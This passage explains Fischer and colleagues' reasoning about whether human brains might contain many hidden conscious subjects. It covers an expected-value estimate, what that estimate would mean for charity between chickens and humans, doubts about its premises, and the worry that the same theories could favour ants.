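Even a small chance of many hidden subjects could matter if there were enough of them. A human has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken. Suppose that each block of 220 million neurons, a chicken's worth, would be a subject if both premises were true, and that each premise has a probability of 0.2. Fischer and colleagues work out the expected number of subjects in a human brain as

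$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 400 + (1 - 0.2 \times 0.2) \times 1 \approx 17,$$

compared with one in a chicken. Some people have taken this kind of reasoning as a reason to favour helping humans over animals.

Fischer and colleagues recommend against acting on it, partly because doing so wouldn't change much. By one estimate, which they cite without endorsing, campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's. If that figure is ten times too high and each human counts for 400 chickens, the campaigns still do 2.5 times as much good per dollar.

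They also doubt the first premise. Much of its support comes from theories that identify what goes on in people's brains when they report being conscious. Such a theory doesn't imply that everything with the same brain activity is conscious, even if it can't report. Having a certain number of neurons isn't sufficient either. A fruit fly has about 200,000, but a random group of 200,000 neurons in a human brain isn't organised to do what a fly's brain does. It evolved to do a small part of a human brain's work.

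Tomasik's point about divergence also makes it harder to know how to help the hidden subjects. An aspirin relieves them too if their welfare follows the person's. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the aspirin makes them better or worse off, and the possible benefits and harms may cancel out.

Fischer and colleagues think that a new argument could easily change any probabilities here and that no foreseeable experiment would settle the question. They would rather investigate than shift money each time the estimate changes. The theories that make hidden subjects in human brains most likely also set a low bar for consciousness, which many small animals would meet. About 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment, so a donor who took the hypothesis seriously might have to put ants ahead of people.
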